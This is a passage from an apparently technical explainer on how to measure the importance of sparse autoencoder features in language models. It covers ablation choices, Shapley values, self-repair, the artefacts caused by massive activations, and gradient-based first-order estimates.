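Here $n$ is the number of variables, $S$ runs over the sets that do not include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the reduction in loss when the model has access only to the variables in $S$. In both Arabic examples, each feature is added first in half of the orderings. With the redundant pair, the feature added first saves 2 nats and the other saves nothing. With the pair that must work together, the first saves nothing and the second saves all 2 nats. In both cases each feature is credited with 1 nat, and the two credits add up to the 2 nats actually saved.

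The Shapley value divides credit more fairly, but it takes a lot of computation. With 100 features active at a token, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets. SAGE samples from these sets, which makes it orders of magnitude faster than a naive calculation from SHAP values (Shapley values for single predictions), but a dictionary has tens of thousands of features, whereas a loan model might have twenty variables. The Shapley value also answers a slightly different question from loss saved. Deleting one of the redundant Arabic features would not change the loss, so its loss saved is zero, while its Shapley value is not. However, the loss saved by each feature in a dictionary does not generally add up to what the dictionary as a whole contributes.

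### Hard cases

Defining importance as loss saved is easiest to defend where it disagrees with variance. If a feature's direction $d_i$ has length one, setting its activation from $f_i$ to zero moves the activation vector by a squared distance of $f_i^2$. A feature with a strength of 10 therefore counts 100 times as much as a feature with a strength of 1 in the SAE's reconstruction error. But some directions have no effect on later layers. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the matrix that writes its output back maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity to zero. A feature whose direction lies entirely in those dimensions could be strong and frequent and still save no loss.

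A method can explain much of the variance in a model's activations without breaking them into features. In *stefanhex's shortform*, stefanhex tried K-means clustering, which replaces each activation vector with the center of the nearest cluster. It explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic SAEs and less than better ones. This was a weekend experiment, and stefanhex did not count the result for or against SAEs, but it suggests that high variance explained is weak evidence about whether individual features matter. Researchers usually check a whole dictionary by putting the SAE's reconstructions back into the model and comparing the resulting loss with the original loss, written $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_{\text{BASE}}$ in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025). OpenAI's researchers made this comparison when they put an SAE into GPT-4. Loss saved applies the same standard to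 a single feature.

Dangerous behavior is a much harder case. Suppose a feature becomes active when the model is about to write code with a security hole, and fires on one token in 10 million. Even if it saves half a nat each time, its total importance is 0.00000005 nats per token, 40,000 times less than that of feature B. Importance when active removes the effect of rarity, but it can still miss the feature. Say that the feature raises the probability of an insecure function call from 2% to 4%, and that in human-written code the insecure call follows 3% of the time in these places. The average loss saved is

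$$0.03 \ln\frac{0.04}{0.02} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.96}{0.98} \approx 0.0008 \text{ nats}$$

This feature doubles how often the model writes the insecure call but barely changes the loss. Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts text, so an insecure call adds no more to the loss than any other equally surprising token. A researcher who cares about insecure code would do better to measure the feature's effect on a different quantity, such as the log-probability of the insecure call. That effect is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, nearly 900 times larger than the effect on the loss. This works only if the researcher already knows which behavior to look for, which a ranking of features by loss doesn't reveal.

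The remaining case is a model that has gone through reinforcement learning, as nearly all chatbots have. After pretraining on text, the model writes answers, and developers score them with a reward and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a calculation or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The model is no longer learning to predict existing text, so a useful feature can raise the cross-entropy on that text. A feature that makes the model politely decline harmful requests might do this, because few web pages contain such refusals. Its importance would then be negative under the original definition.

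One possible fix is to compute the loss on answers the model itself has written. The true frequencies $q$ are then the model's own probabilities $p$, so by the calculation above, the average loss saved is the KL divergence between the model with the feature and the model without it. This can't be negative, and it measures how much the feature changes what the model writes, but not whether the change makes the answers better.

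The closer analogue of loss saved is reward saved:

$$\Delta_i^{R} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[R(y)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(-i)}}\,[R(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over complete answers, $\pi^{(-i)}$ is the same distribution with the feature removed from the model, and $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. A positive value again means that the feature helps. This measurement takes far more computation, because each answer gives only one score while a page of text gives a loss at every token. If the reward is simply right or wrong and the model is right half the time, detecting a change of one percentage point at two standard errors takes about 20,000 answers with the feature and another 20,000 without it. The answers without the feature have to be generated again for each feature tested. Backpropagation also can't pass directly through the reward, because the model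 samples its tokens at random and the checker may be an ordinary program, so the gradient has to be estimated indirectly, which adds noise.

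## Measuring importance by removing the feature

To measure how much a feature reduces a model's loss, a researcher compares the loss from an ordinary run with the loss from a run in which the feature is removed partway through the computation. Removing the feature this way is called ablation. The result depends on several choices in the procedure, and even a careful measurement can rank the wrong features highest.

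### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer the SAE reads, and store the activation vector $x$ at each token.
2. Encode each vector with the SAE to get the feature activations $f_j$ and the error term $\varepsilon$.
3. Replace $f_i$ with a reference value $r$, at one token or at every token.
4. Rebuild the vector, with or without $\varepsilon$, and put it back into the model.
5. Run the remaining layers, compute the loss, and subtract the loss of a run in which $f_i$ kept its own value.

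If the researcher keeps the error term, the new vector differs from the original only in the contribution of feature $i$:

$$x' = x + (r - f_i)\,d_i$$

If the SAE's error term is kept, the comparison is with the unmodified model. Without the error term, the starting point is the SAE's reconstruction, so $x' = \hat{x} + (r - f_i)\,d_i$, and the comparison run has to use $\hat{x}$ too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measure importance this way. Both versions move the vector by the same amount, but later layers may respond differently from the two starting points. Removing the feature from $\hat{x}$ but comparing with the unmodified model can distort the result more. If the SAE's errors alone raise the loss by 0.1 nats, a feature that reduces the loss by 0.002 nats would seem to reduce it by 0.102, and the same 0.1 would be added to every other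 feature's result.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep the error term and give an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They had ranked features with a statistical method based on how activations vary with the answer. Zeroing the top-ranked feature at every token but the first hardly changed the probability, although it moved the activations four times as far as zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature. Zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403. That feature therefore makes the prediction worse on this token, and its loss saved is ln(0.349/0.403), or −0.14 nats. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

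Each feature needs its own run. Delisle and Tan rank features on about 33,000 tokens of text, so a dictionary of 3,072 features requires processing about 100 million tokens, and one with 16 million features would require about 500 billion. Researchers can reduce the computation by not rerunning the layers before the SAE and by skipping texts on which the feature is never active. The computation that remains is still the main reason to use gradients to estimate the loss saved.

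### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is the most common reference value. Mean ablation uses the feature's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another randomly chosen text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces optimal ablation, which uses the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss. Li and Janson find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

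They argue that a replacement value can do two kinds of damage. It deletes the original value's information, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component gives no information, the classifier should put 50% on each answer, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead holds the value for the wrong input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Importance should include only the loss from deletion. Among all methods whose replacement value does not depend on the text, optimal ablation gives the lowest loss, because the average loss over random replacements can't be lower than the loss with the best single value. Any extra loss under another of these methods therefore comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing if every possible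 value gives later layers false information.

A small example shows how much the reference can matter. Suppose a feature is active on every token, and its activation $f$ is 8 when the next token is A (75% of the time) and 12 when it is B. Later layers have adapted to the feature's usual level, so the logit of B minus the logit of A is $f - 10$. With the feature in place, the loss is 0.127 nats.

| Replacement | Value | Loss without the feature (nats) | Loss saved (nats) |
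|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.500 | 2.373 |
| Resampled | 8 or 12 | 0.877 | 0.750 |
| Mean | 9 | 0.563 | 0.436 |
| Optimal | 8.90 | 0.562 | 0.435 |

Zero ablation gives more than five times the optimal figure because it makes the model almost certain of A on every token, including the quarter of tokens where B comes next. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these methods on one scale. A dose of +1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between its values on two contrasting texts, and −1 is its value on the opposite text. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of +5 when A comes next and −5 when B does, while mean ablation is +0.5 or −0.5. In the paper's experiments, effects changed roughly linearly with dose between −1 and +1 and levelled off below −1.

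Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". They measured each component's effect by how far removing it moved the model's predictions from the original ones. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% as large as under zero ablation, 18% as large as under resampling and 33% as large as under mean ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared these rankings with one from a more careful method, which replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The study did not test SAE features.

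Zero is a better reference for most SAE features than for an attention head, because a sparse feature is zero on most tokens and later layers usually receive that value. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 on those, its overall mean is 0.05, so mean and zero ablation have almost the same effect where it is active. Resampling would usually pick zero at those tokens too, but it would also activate the feature on about 1% of the tokens where it was inactive. Features that are active on most tokens are closer to the example in the table.

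### Why single effects do not add up

The redundant pair of Arabic features, each with an importance of zero, is an extreme case. Milder cases are probably common, and they can occur even when the two features carry different information. Suppose two features each raise the logit of the right token by 3 relative to the only competing token, and the two tokens are tied without them. The loss is 0.693 nats with neither feature, 0.049 with one and 0.002 with both. Removing either feature raises the loss by 0.046, but removing both raises it by 0.691, which is 7.5 times the sum of the separate effects. The softmax alone causes this, because one feature already makes the loss so low that adding the second can reduce it only slightly.

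According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing one SAE feature understates its role for two reasons. The SAE may have split one of the model's features into several, so the others still carry the information. The model can also recover the same information from another token, where a different feature holds it. The study therefore adds features to the activations and looks for changes in behavior, which avoids the problem but doesn't measure how much a feature reduces the loss.

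Later layers can also make up for a removal, which researchers call self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a well-studied case in GPT-2-small, on the same kind of sentence that Li and Janson used. Three attention heads help write the right name into the output. The gap between the logits of the right and wrong names is normally 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

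Gong and colleagues also prove that no measurement on the intact model is guaranteed to find such backups. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed (none) as a component that does nothing. Gong and colleagues tell the two apart by measuring each component's effect with the main heads present and again after removing them, then ranking components by how much the effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at finding the eight known backups, while ranking by single removals scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researcher has to know which main heads to remove first, so the method extends a list of important components instead of producing one from scratch.

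Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later neurons oppose the main ones all the time, so they don't need to switch on as backups. On this account, removing a main neuron also removes what the later neurons were opposing. The team asked four chat models whether factual statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal in those neurons and measured how later neurons responded. In Gemma-2-9B, one later neuron worked against the right verdict by 2.1 logits in the unmodified model and supported it by 3.9 after the change. Its contribution changed in proportion to the signal, as did those of most others: of 81 later neurons and similar directions, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also finds later layers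 correcting earlier ones during ordinary runs, on nearly all tokens. Under either explanation, removing a main neuron understates its contribution, and an opposing neuron that helps keep predictions calibrated can look useless or harmful when measured alone.

Most of this evidence comes from neurons and attention heads. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested SAE features directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. They took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them while holding everything else fixed, including the error term, and measured the model's behavior. They then fitted a sum of individual feature effects to 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. The sum never fitted perfectly in any of their 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, but it often came close. Across 18 main settings, the rank correlation between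 predicted and measured behavior on new subsets averaged 0.978, and adding a term for each pair of features raised it to 0.996. The sum did much worse when they combined features to steer a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where the correlation was 0.587, or 0.779 with pair terms.

That result is more encouraging than it would be for single removals from an intact model, because Ma and colleagues estimate each feature's effect as an average over cases in which about half of the other features are missing. In the redundant Arabic pair, the loss is 3 nats with neither feature and 1 nat otherwise. Their method would give each feature an effect of 1 nat, and the sum would explain two thirds of the variation, although removing either feature alone from the intact model does not change the loss. Removing two features together can also have less effect than the sum of their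 separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on data from single cells, removing two related SAE features together had about 74% of their summed effect in the median case, and none of 20 pairs exceeded the sum.

### Are SAE features special?

Almost any change to a model's activations tends to raise the loss, so a rise alone does not show that the model uses a feature. In an early test of this, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. Lindsey sampled tokens where each feature was active, multiplied the feature's activation by 0 or 2, and measured the average rise in loss. The two changes move the activation vector the same distance in opposite directions. For comparison, Lindsey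 also moved the vectors the same distance in other ways.

Lindsey noted that a random direction is a weak comparison because SAEs favor high-variance directions, which probably matter more to later layers anyway. Lindsey therefore tried stronger comparisons too, and reached the preliminary conclusion that the model responds to feature values significantly more than chance would predict.

Having a larger effect than a random change is weak evidence that a feature is important, however, because even an SAE's errors can pass that test. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT 2* describes a puzzling result by Gurnee (2024), in which replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and so adding only the SAE's error, changes the output much more than a random change of the same size. A harder test compares features with other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*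 (2026) removes a few features chosen for their role in a task and, as a control, the same number of others that are active about as often and as strongly. On one task, removing nine chosen features at the last token of the prompt reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, though in one case by only 4.3 percentage points.

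### When the most important features do not recur

If the top features in an importance ranking reflect the model rather than the SAE's random start, an SAE trained from a different start should find them again. Delisle and Tan tested this on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the 64 largest activations at each token, on the residual stream in the middle of each model. Each dictionary had four times as many entries as the stream has dimensions, and for most models they trained five SAEs with different random seeds. They measured each feature's total importance by setting it to zero and recording the average rise in cross-entropy over all predictions on Wikipedia text. They counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

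In the five most affected models, about half of all SAE features had a match in another SAE, but few of the most important ones did. Depending on the model, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. This happens only at the top of the ranking, and across the whole dictionary, more important features are slightly more likely to have a match.

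The ranking goes wrong because of a small number of huge values, called massive activations, that early layers write into a few dimensions, often at the first token. These values help control where attention goes. They are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for at least 93% of the variance in the residual stream of the affected models. An SAE has to reconstruct this component accurately, and it can do so in many ways.

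Suppose the vector to rebuild is $a\,v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction and $a$ its strength. One feature pointing along $v$ is enough. Two features that mostly point elsewhere also work:

$$d_1 = 0.316\,v + 0.949\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.316\,v - 0.949\,u$$

Here $u$ is at right angles to $v$. If both features have an activation of $1.58a$, their $u$ parts cancel and they sum to exactly $a\,v$. Removing both features leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one leaves a larger error of $2.5a^2$. Of that, $2.25a^2$ lies along $u$, because the remaining feature's $u$ part is no longer cancelled.

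TopK training limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor the single aligned feature. Another SAE can use a different direction in place of $u$, and its two features will then be very different from these. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. They found 38 to 106 in each model, about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

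If this explanation is right, most of the damage should come from the $u$ parts. Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting the contribution of each top-50 feature into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the part at right angles leaves the reconstruction of the dominant direction unchanged. In GPT-2, removing the 50 whole features one at a time raises the loss by a total of 4.83 nats per prediction. The total is 4.71 when only the parts at right angles are removed, and 0.06 when only the parts along the dominant direction are removed. Across nine models, the parts at right angles accounted for between 71% and 107% of the whole-feature total.

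In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the top 50 features one at a time raises the loss by a total of 5.50 nats, and removing all 50 at once raises it by a similar amount, 5.65. But the increases come from different parts of the features. In the separate removals, the parts at right angles to the dominant direction raise the loss by a total of 5.07 nats, and the parts along it by only 0.28. In the joint removal, the parts at right angles raise the loss by only 1.98, because many of them cancel, while the parts along the dominant direction raise it by 4.43. The group as a whole therefore carries something the model needs, but the individual measurements mostly reflect the effect of removing one member of a balanced group.

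Zeroing a tile does raise the loss, but most of the rise looks like what Li and Janson call spoofing, because removing one tile leaves a large vector in a direction where the model had put nothing. Keeping the error term would probably not help, since the change is still $-f_i d_i$.

Other reference values help only in some cases. In GPT-2, only 4.0% of the top 50 recurred under mean ablation, and the same share recurred under resampling at every token. Replacing an active feature's value with another of its own nonzero values raised this to 83%, because both tiles stay on. In Pythia-1.4B, the same replacement rule reached only 27.5%. Rankings based on gradients had the same problem.

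Delisle and Tan fix this problem by subtracting the dominant direction from the activations, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the direction back to the output unchanged. In the models where the top 50 features had recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, the share of them that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur after the repair |
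|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Two other changes support the explanation. Adding a penalty on the size of activations to TopK training raised recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Tiles need larger activations than a single aligned feature, so the penalty discourages them. SAEs trained with ReLU and such a penalty from the start did not have the problem in any of the eight models compared. For an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity to the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This drops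 0.7–3.9% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur.

A feature that recurs does not depend on the random seed, but the model may still not use it. Delisle and Tan also tried to flip a sentence's subject–verb agreement by changing five features chosen from each top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they dropped the tiles from the ranking, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. The corrected ranking is better at finding useful features in these models, but it still does not work very well on this task.

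### Features that never fire

A measured importance of zero can also mean that the feature was never active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model with 32 known features in 8 dimensions, of which the model represented 22. In a deliberately poor SAE, removing 17 of the 22 closest matches had no effect, because they were never active when the true feature was present. A good SAE had 2 such cases, even though their cosine similarity to the true directions was above 0.9999. In a rerun with fixed random seeds, the good SAE again had 2, and the poor one had 3 among the 18 matches that met the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.90.

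In the good SAE, antipodal pairs explain both cases. The SAE learned a single direction for the two members of each pair, and because its activations can't be negative, its feature fires for one member and never for the other. Pushing the activations backwards along that direction still produced the missing feature in the toy model's output. Importance when active is undefined for a feature that never fires, so researchers should report how often a feature fires alongside its importance. In a small check of a published SAE for GPT-2-small, Bal found that one of the seven directions that matched a concept never fired.

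### How importance is spread over a dictionary

The full curve of feature importance in a language model, from the most important feature to the least, is still largely unmeasured. Delisle and Tan give the best figures for the top of the curve. In GPT-2, the average effect of a top-50 feature is 0.097 nats per prediction with the tiles included and 0.013 without them. The tiles make up only about 1% of each dictionary but account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of its total importance. Including them would therefore make an importance curve look much steeper at the top than it is.

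The corrected figures fall as models grow. In the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, the average effect of a top-50 feature is 0.025 nats at 70 million parameters, 0.018 at 160 million, 0.0064 at 1.4 billion and 0.0050 at 6.9 billion. The dictionaries also grow, from 2,048 entries to 16,384, so some of the decline may come from splitting the same information among more features. The decline is also consistent with the earlier finding that removing a French-detecting neuron does far less damage in a large model than in a small one.

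On a single task, importance can be concentrated in a few features or neurons, as with the nine features whose removal cut accuracy to 18.4% and the one or two neurons that account for more than half of a true-or-false verdict. This concentration does not show up in a ranking averaged over all text, because each task makes up only a small part of the text.

The rest of the curve is harder to measure. The rarest features that Delisle and Tan include are active on about one token in 1,000, or around 30 tokens in their sample, which is too few for a reliable average. A larger sample would require a longer run for every feature.

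## Estimating the loss saved from one backward pass

Measuring exactly how much loss a feature saves by removing it takes an extra forward pass for each feature. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M have 32,768 features each, 64 times the dimension of the vectors they decompose. Measuring every feature in one SAE on one batch of text therefore takes up to 32,768 forward passes on top of the ordinary one. The model has six layers with three SAEs each, so covering all of them takes up to about 590,000. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the loss saved by every feature.

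### Replacing the removal with a slope

Suppose we hold everything at the SAE's layer fixed, including the error term, and vary only the activation $f_i$. The loss is then a function of one number. An ordinary run gives its value at the actual activation, and a backward pass gives its slope there. To find the loss saved, we need its value at zero. Taylor's theorem connects the three:

$$L(0) = L(f_i) - f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} + \frac{f_i^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial f_i^2}\bigg|_{\xi}$$

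The slope in the second term is the one at the actual activation. The last term contains the curvature of the loss at some point $\xi$ between 0 and $f_i$. Subtracting $L(f_i)$ from both sides leaves the loss saved on the left. If we then drop the curvature term and use the chain rule for the slope, we get the first-order estimate:

$$\Delta_i \;\approx\; -f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} \;=\; -f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x L)$$

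If a feature lowers the loss, the loss has a negative slope with respect to it, so the minus sign makes the estimate positive. For a reference value $r$ other than zero, such as the feature's mean, the estimate uses $r - f_i$ instead of $-f_i$ and needs no additional backward pass.

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) derives the same product for removing feature maps from image networks. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. The paper ignores the curvature term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because the ReLU function tends to keep it small. The term can still be large for a particular feature, especially a strongly active one, because it grows with the square of the activation.

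Here is a case where the estimate works. Only two tokens are possible, and without the feature the logit of the right one is higher by 2. The feature adds its activation to that gap, so the loss is

$$L(f) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-(2+f)}\right)$$

With an activation of 0.2, the loss is 0.1051 nats. Without the feature it is 0.1269, so the true saving is 0.0218. The slope at 0.2 is −0.0998, which is minus the probability the model gives to the wrong token. Multiplying the slope by −0.2 gives an estimate of 0.0200, about 9% too low. The curvature at 0.2 is 0.090, so the dropped second-order term is roughly ½ × 0.2² × 0.090 = 0.0018 nats, which accounts for nearly all of the error. The estimate is low because the loss curve gets steeper as the feature weakens. With a much larger activation, the curve would be almost flat at that point and the estimate far too small, a problem known as saturation.

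### One gradient for a whole dictionary

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is the same for every feature at a given token. Only the direction $d_i$ and the activation $f_i$ differ. Take an activation vector with just three dimensions and a gradient of (−0.04, 0.03, 0), and suppose four features are active:

| Feature | Activation $f_i$ | Direction $d_i$ | Slope $d_i \cdot \nabla_x L$ | Estimated loss saved (nats) |
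|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.048 | 0.240 |
| B | 2 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.014 | 0.028 |
| C | 10 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.030 | −0.090 |

C is the strongest feature, but its estimated effect is zero because the loss has zero slope along its direction. D makes the prediction worse. In April 2024, Anthropic wrote the slopes for all features in matrix form as $D^\top \nabla_x L$, where the columns of the matrix $D$ are the feature directions.

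The whole procedure is short:

1. Run the model on a batch of texts, store the activation vector $x_t$ at the SAE's layer for every token, and compute the cross-entropy loss at every token.
2. Add up the losses of all the tokens and run one backward pass from the sum, as far back as the SAE's layer. Store the gradient $g_t$ with respect to each $x_t$.
3. Encode each $x_t$ with the SAE to get the activations $f_i(t)$.
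4. For every active feature at every token, compute $e_i(t) = -f_i(t)\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$.
5. For each feature, keep four running totals: the number of active tokens, the sum of $e_i$, the sum of $|e_i|$, and the sum of $e_i^2$.
6. After enough text, divide the sum of $e_i$ by the number of active tokens to estimate importance when active, or by the number of all tokens to estimate total importance.

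Because the backward pass starts from the summed loss, the estimates include effects on later tokens. Texts in a batch do not affect one another, so their losses can go into the same sum. Starting from the average loss, which training software usually reports, is an easy mistake. With eight texts of 128 tokens, it makes every estimate 1,024 times too small.

The SAE is not part of the forward pass, so its reconstruction errors cannot distort the loss. The estimate corresponds to removing a feature while leaving the error term in place.

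Only the signed total estimates loss saved. In a trained model, though, the signed values tend to average close to zero, so we also need the other two totals. The absolute values show how large a feature's effects are in either direction, and the squares can stand in for the curvature. The absolute total depends on whether we take absolute values before or after summing over a text. If a feature has estimates of +0.3 and −0.3 at two tokens of one text, the average absolute value per token is 0.3, but summing over the text first gives zero. On ordinary text, Marks and colleagues sum a feature's effects over the tokens first and then average over texts.

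Nanda's *Attribution Patching* puts a backward pass at about twice the computation of a forward pass, so the estimate takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Exact removal takes nearly 33,000. Step 4 adds almost nothing because only active features need a dot product. With a very wide dictionary, encoding can take the most computation, but exact removal also requires encoding.

Besides dropping the curvature, the linear estimate misses interactions between removals, because the estimates for separate removals always add up to the estimate for removing everything together. For the feature that tracks an article's topic, the measured effects of removing it at one token at a time can add up to far less than the effect of removing it everywhere, but the gradient estimates for the two are equal. The estimates for several features at one layer also add up, so this procedure can't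 show that two of them are redundant, even with more gradient data. Nanda points out that the estimates don't add up across layers, since an activation in a later layer depends partly on the earlier ones.

### Why the gradient alone is not an importance

In the comments on *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, Wassname suggests adding up the gradient over a few batches, which is close to the first-order estimate but leaves out three things.

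The estimate includes the activation because a slope is the change in loss per unit of activation, and that unit is arbitrary. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, a direction of length one and a slope of −0.05, which gives an estimated saving of 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 nats. If we double the activation and halve the direction, the feature's contribution to the vector, $f_i d_i$, stays the same, and so does the loss. The slope halves to −0.025, so a ranking by slope would move the feature down, but the estimated saving is still 8 × 0.025 = 0.20 nats.

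SAEs do differ in this way. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic stopped forcing feature directions to have length one. The new penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its direction, so the training loss doesn't depend on how a feature's contribution is split between the two. After training, the team rescales every feature to length one, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged and makes activations comparable again. This rescaling would change a ranking by slope but not a ranking by activation times slope.

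Fixing the length only settles the units. A feature still has a slope on tokens where it is absent, and that slope describes what would happen if someone added a little of the feature. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, then 999 of every 1,000 slopes in the accumulated gradient come from tokens where it contributed nothing. Multiplying each slope by the feature's activation on that token sets those 999 to zero.

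The activation and slope also have to be multiplied at each token before summing. For example, suppose a feature is active on two tokens, with an activation of 10 and a slope of −0.1 on the first, and an activation of 1 and a slope of +0.1 on the second. The estimated savings are 1.0 and −0.1 nats, for a total of 0.9 nats. If the slopes were averaged first, they would cancel, and multiplying by the average activation would give zero.

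Wassname later tried IA3, a fine-tuning method that learns a multiplier for each activation, and read the learned multipliers as importances. Accuracy rose by only 1–2%, which wassname found strange. This would be less strange if the model already uses most of its activations at about the right strength, because their multipliers would then stay near 1 whether or not the activations matter. A multiplier can still help measure importance if we keep it fixed at 1 and look at the slope of the loss with respect to it.

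### Pruning neurons and attention heads

That device is more than thirty years old. In 1989 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units of a small neural network they could cut. They defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, which is loss saved under another name. They also ran into the same expense: with $n$ units and $p$ training examples, exact measurement takes on the order of $np$ presentations. So they imagined a gate $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the output of unit $i$. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 it is gone. They estimated relevance as

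$$\hat\rho_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\bigg|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

The gate stays at 1, and backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to it in the usual way. If we put such a gate on an SAE feature, so that its activation becomes $\alpha_i f_i$, the chain rule gives $-\partial L/\partial \alpha_i = -f_i\,\partial L/\partial f_i$, which is the first-order estimate again. The product does not depend on the activation's units because the gate is a fraction of the activation, whatever its scale.

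Mozer and Smolensky tested the estimate on a network with four inputs, of which only the first mattered for the task. Averaged over 100 training runs, the first input had a true relevance of 5.36 and an estimated relevance of 0.46, and the estimates for the other inputs were between −0.03 and 0.01. The estimate for the first input was less than a tenth of the true value, but it was still large enough to identify that input as the one that mattered.

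In a second test, the estimates depended heavily on the choice of error function. One hidden unit had learned a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases, and another had learned the single exception. With an error proportional to the distance from the target, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception. With the squared error they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception above the rule. The slope of the squared error shrinks to zero as the output reaches its target. Because the network learned the exception last, the one case it still got slightly wrong outweighed the 15 it had already learned. The network was therefore trained with the squared error, but relevance was measured with the proportional error. The slope of cross-entropy also shrinks toward zero when the model is nearly certain of the right token.

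The derivative also fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average with a weight of 0.8 on the old value and 0.2 on the new one.

Thirty years later, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same gate to the attention heads of transformers. Their score for a head $h$ is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

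where $\xi_h$ is the gate and $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$. The right-hand side is activation times gradient for a vector instead of a single number. They call the absolute value crucial, because without it strongly positive and strongly negative examples cancel. What they gain in stability they lose in meaning, since the score no longer separates heads that help from heads that hurt.

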